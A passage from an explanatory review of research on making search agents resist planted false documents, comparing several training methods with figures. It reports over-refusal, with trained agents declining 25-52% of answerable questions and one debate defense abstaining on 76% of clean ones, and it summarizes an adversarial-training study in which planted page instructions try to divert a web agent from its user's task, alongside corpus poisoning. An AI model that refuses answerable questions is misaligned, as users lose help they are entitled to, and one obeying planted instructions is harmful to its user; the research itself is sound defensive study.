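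Finding the evidence more often can't explain the whole improvement. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches in the earlier audit, it reached the evidence slightly more often than the new agent does, yet it deferred almost twice as often. The new training also changed what the agent does when it finds the evidence and when it doesn't.

### How much of the gain is silence?

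An agent can avoid repeating falsehoods by declining to answer. The same tests include MADAM-RAG, a defense in which copies of a model debate the retrieved documents. With this defense, an untrained 7B model deferred on only 7.4% of questions at one echo, but it also abstained on 76% of questions when the corpus was clean.

The trained agents are less extreme, but they do decline many questions that they could have answered:

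| Share of questions declined | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence deleted | 37.6% | 52.5% |
| Evidence available | 27.8% | 25.0% |
| Seven ordinary question sets | 25.8% | 33.7% |

Some of these refusals are sensible, since an agent that hasn't found the evidence has no indication that it exists. But the Qwen agent abstained only about 10 points more often when the evidence was missing, a gap no larger than some models had before this training. The Llama agent's gap of 27.5 points is much better, though it comes from a single training run.

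On the ordinary question sets, 47.1% of the Qwen agent's answers were correct, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that the agents gain precision mostly by choosing which questions to answer. Yang and colleagues argue that this is not the only cause, because the agents also beat their rivals on the questions they chose to answer. The Llama agent was right on 54.6% of the questions it answered. The exact-match agent was right on 51.6% of those same questions, but on only 19.6% of the ones the Llama agent declined. About three points of the Llama agent's advantage therefore come from better answers, and about 11 from skipping hard questions. For the Qwen agent, better answers account for about three points and skipping hard questions for five or six.

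Knowing which questions to skip is useful, and a user may well prefer no answer to one that is wrong four times out of five. But the agents answer fewer questions correctly overall. The Qwen agent was right on 34.9% of all questions, and Search-R1 on 38.4%.

### Familiar lies and surprising truths

A Qwen model wrote the echoes for training and for one of the two test sets, and Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote those for the other. After training, the 7B agent deferred on 19.0% of questions with eight Qwen echoes and on 38.8% with eight Phi-4 echoes. Before training, the rates were nearly equal, at 57.1% and 60.5%.

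The agent found the evidence almost as often in both sets, so its searching skill transferred well. Most of the difference arose when it missed the evidence, in which case it accepted the familiar writer's claim 31.9% of the time and the unfamiliar writer's claim 57.0% of the time. It seems to have learned partly to react to a certain way of writing. Both test sets use the same kind of falsehood, a short unsupported statement about a Wikipedia subject, so the results don't show how the agent would handle a forged study or a convincing product review.

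The true echoes should have kept the agent from rejecting all echoes, but false ones outnumbered them. During reinforcement learning, 40% of the altered corpora contained false echoes and 15% contained true ones. An unsupported echo was therefore false about 73% of the time, and an agent could earn reward by distrusting all such echoes.

The 7B agent did become more reluctant to accept true echoes, which were unsupported claims that happened to be right. Across the two test sets, eight true echoes raised its accuracy by about 16 points, from 27% to 44%, compared with almost 30 points for Search-R1 and the untrained model. Its distrust was only partial, since it still benefited from the echoes.

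The rewritten evidence roughly tests how the agent responds when a reliable source contradicts what the model may remember. The agent's accuracy fell from 27% on the clean corpus to 15%, while Search-R1's fell from 26% to 17%. Yang and colleagues report that their agent sometimes abstained when the edited passage conflicted with its memory. One tenth of the altered corpora used in its training contained rewritten evidence, which was apparently too little to prevent these abstentions.

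### Half true, half false

A simpler approach is to mix true and false documents in equal numbers and reward correct answers. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests this on models that receive fixed passages and do not search. It also introduces a more elaborate method called Knowledgeable-R1.

In Knowledgeable-R1, the model first answers a question without documents. The training program then adds the documents to the prompt and calculates the probability that the model would give the same answer. If that answer is right and the answers based on the documents tend to be wrong, the update raises that probability. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't stop relying on its memory too soon.

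The table averages three question sets for each kind of document:

| Method | Qwen 7B, false documents | Qwen 7B, true documents | Llama 8B, false documents | Llama 8B, true documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no documents | 28.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | 31.8% |
| Prompted, with documents | 10.9% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 24.2% | 78.3% | 38.8% | 80.1% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 36.9% | 77.2% | 47.0% | 78.0% |

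The third row is the most direct evidence that false documents in training can teach an agent to doubt. Training on this mixture with only an ordinary outcome reward roughly doubled accuracy with false documents and also raised accuracy with true ones. This supports the argument that outcome rewards make agents trusting when training contains too few convincing false documents.

Knowledgeable-R1 raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points when documents were false and lowered it by one or two when they were true, although according to the abstract the method causes no degradation when documents are accurate. The loss should appear in cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. In those cases, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.1% on one question set and rose by a point on another.

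The models had no second page to consult, so they could tell a false document from a true one only by comparing it with memory or by spotting traces of the editing, which is different from checking sources. On one set, the Qwen model correctly answered 22.6% of the questions for which the document was false and its original memory had been wrong. Training may have improved its recall, or the altered documents may have retained clues to the original answer. Memory also doesn't help with events after the model's training. The same limit applies to the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes models to return to memory when the retrieved evidence is unreliable.

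### Rewarding the use of sources

Zhao, Hao and colleagues reward an agent for how it handles its sources instead of for its final answer. They began with 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic correctness check. In a third of the answers, several citations traced back to the same original source. Another eighth overlooked a conflict between documents.

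The reward model checks in sequence whether an answer's main claim cites a relevant document, whether at least two sources support it, and whether those sources are independent. If the documents disagree, it also checks whether the answer acknowledges this, attributes each side to its source, and weighs the authority and date of each source. The score depends on how many checks the answer passes before it fails one.

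Real answers seldom reach the later questions, so the researchers built examples that do, partly by adding the disguised documents described earlier. A reward model trained on these examples was 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate than one trained on unmodified answers.

They then used a 4-billion-parameter reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes answers from fixed search results. The average score from an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. The share of answers that passed the check for handling conflicts rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, though only 9.8% passed every check. Unlike the Wikipedia snapshot, these search results include the site, date and an authority rating, so the model can practice judging sources as well as claims.

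But Zhao, Hao and colleagues deliberately left factual correctness out of the reward. The experiment doesn't show how often the model carefully weighed two sources and still chose the wrong one. The model also didn't do its own searching, where the echo audit found the greatest weakness.

Lee and colleagues train agents to review their own searches. After answering, the agent rereads its rollout in a fresh context, lists the conditions in the question and decides whether it has evidence for each. The part of the reward that covers this review adds 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and subtracts 2 for spoiling a correct one. Their agent averaged 42.9% on ten tests, compared with 34.5% for the best of the other search agents. The review helps an agent notice missing evidence, but a false page that states the answer would seem to supply that evidence.

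### Training against an opponent that adapts

An agent trained on a fixed set of false documents can learn the habits of whoever wrote them. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in a different problem, where a web page contains an instruction meant to divert an agent from its user's task. They train a 4-billion-parameter agent in a simulated web where a language model generates each page.

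In the first stage, another model invents form-filling tasks and earns the highest reward for those the agent completes about half the time. In the second, an adversary plants one instruction in a page and earns a reward only if the agent fails a task it completed without the instruction. The agent trains on new attacks, old attacks and clean tasks, so it has to resist planted instructions and still complete tasks on ordinary pages.

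| Condition | Tasks completed before training | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Adversaries from training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| An adversary not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

The gain against the unseen adversary suggests that the agent learned more than the habits of the adversaries it trained against, and its better score on clean pages rules out blanket refusal. But much of the improvement seems to come from general competence, since its score against the training adversaries had already reached 54.3% after the first stage, before it had seen any planted instructions.

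Hashmi and colleagues measured robustness only inside the simulator, with a language model judging success. They also tested the first-stage agent in a real browser, but only on clean tasks, where it completed 44.4%, up from 25.6%. It is unknown whether resistance to planted instructions also carries over to real pages.

Planted instructions are also easier to reject in principle than false claims. An agent can ignore an instruction because its user didn't give it, but to reject a false date it needs evidence about the date or the source. Nobody seems to have trained a search agent against an adversary that writes such claims. A suitable adversary would earn a reward for misleading the agent only when the agent could still find the true answer, because otherwise it could earn the reward by making questions impossible to answer.

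### Telling the agent about its sources

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and give the agent evidence about a source as it reads. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, gave 19 models 60 misleading documents on subjects such as finance, health and charity, and asked whether to include each one in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88% of them. Adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered this to 39%, adding a critical description of the source lowered it to 15%, and adding both lowered it to 5%.

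The models can use such information, and they responded more strongly to a warning about the source than to a correction of the claim. But every document in the test was misleading and every warning was justified. A model that rejects anything with a warning attached would get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether a model is judging the document or just following the warning. In practice, someone also has to produce the warnings, and Schlichtkrull notes that current fact-checking systems judge only 60–65% of real claims correctly.

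In *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026), the agent's software makes these assessments. A model scores each page separately for relevance and credibility, and if a relevant page scores low on credibility, the agent looks for more authoritative sources. Separate scores prevent a page from seeming reliable just because it answers the question. The system produced better research reports than comparable systems, but the researchers didn't test it with planted falsehoods.

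Filters that look for repetition can remove true claims along with false ones. TrustRAG groups similar passages and discards those that look planted. In the *EchoSpec* tests, it lowered the untrained 7B model's deference at eight echoes from 58.8% to 22.8%. But when the eight echoes were true, it discarded correct claims, and accuracy fell from about 47% to 23%.

To check a claim, an agent also needs other evidence to compare it with. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which studies AI agents that work on computer security, reports that prompting agents to verify claims and having them search several sources help when the agents have better competing evidence. In the first minutes after the Eagles' win in February 2025, an agent might have found only a single, accurate report. An agent that insists on independent confirmation would have rejected it, just as it would reject a single false report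 of a win in 2023. To learn to tell such reports apart, it would need training examples in which a lone, surprising report is sometimes true and the publisher is identified.
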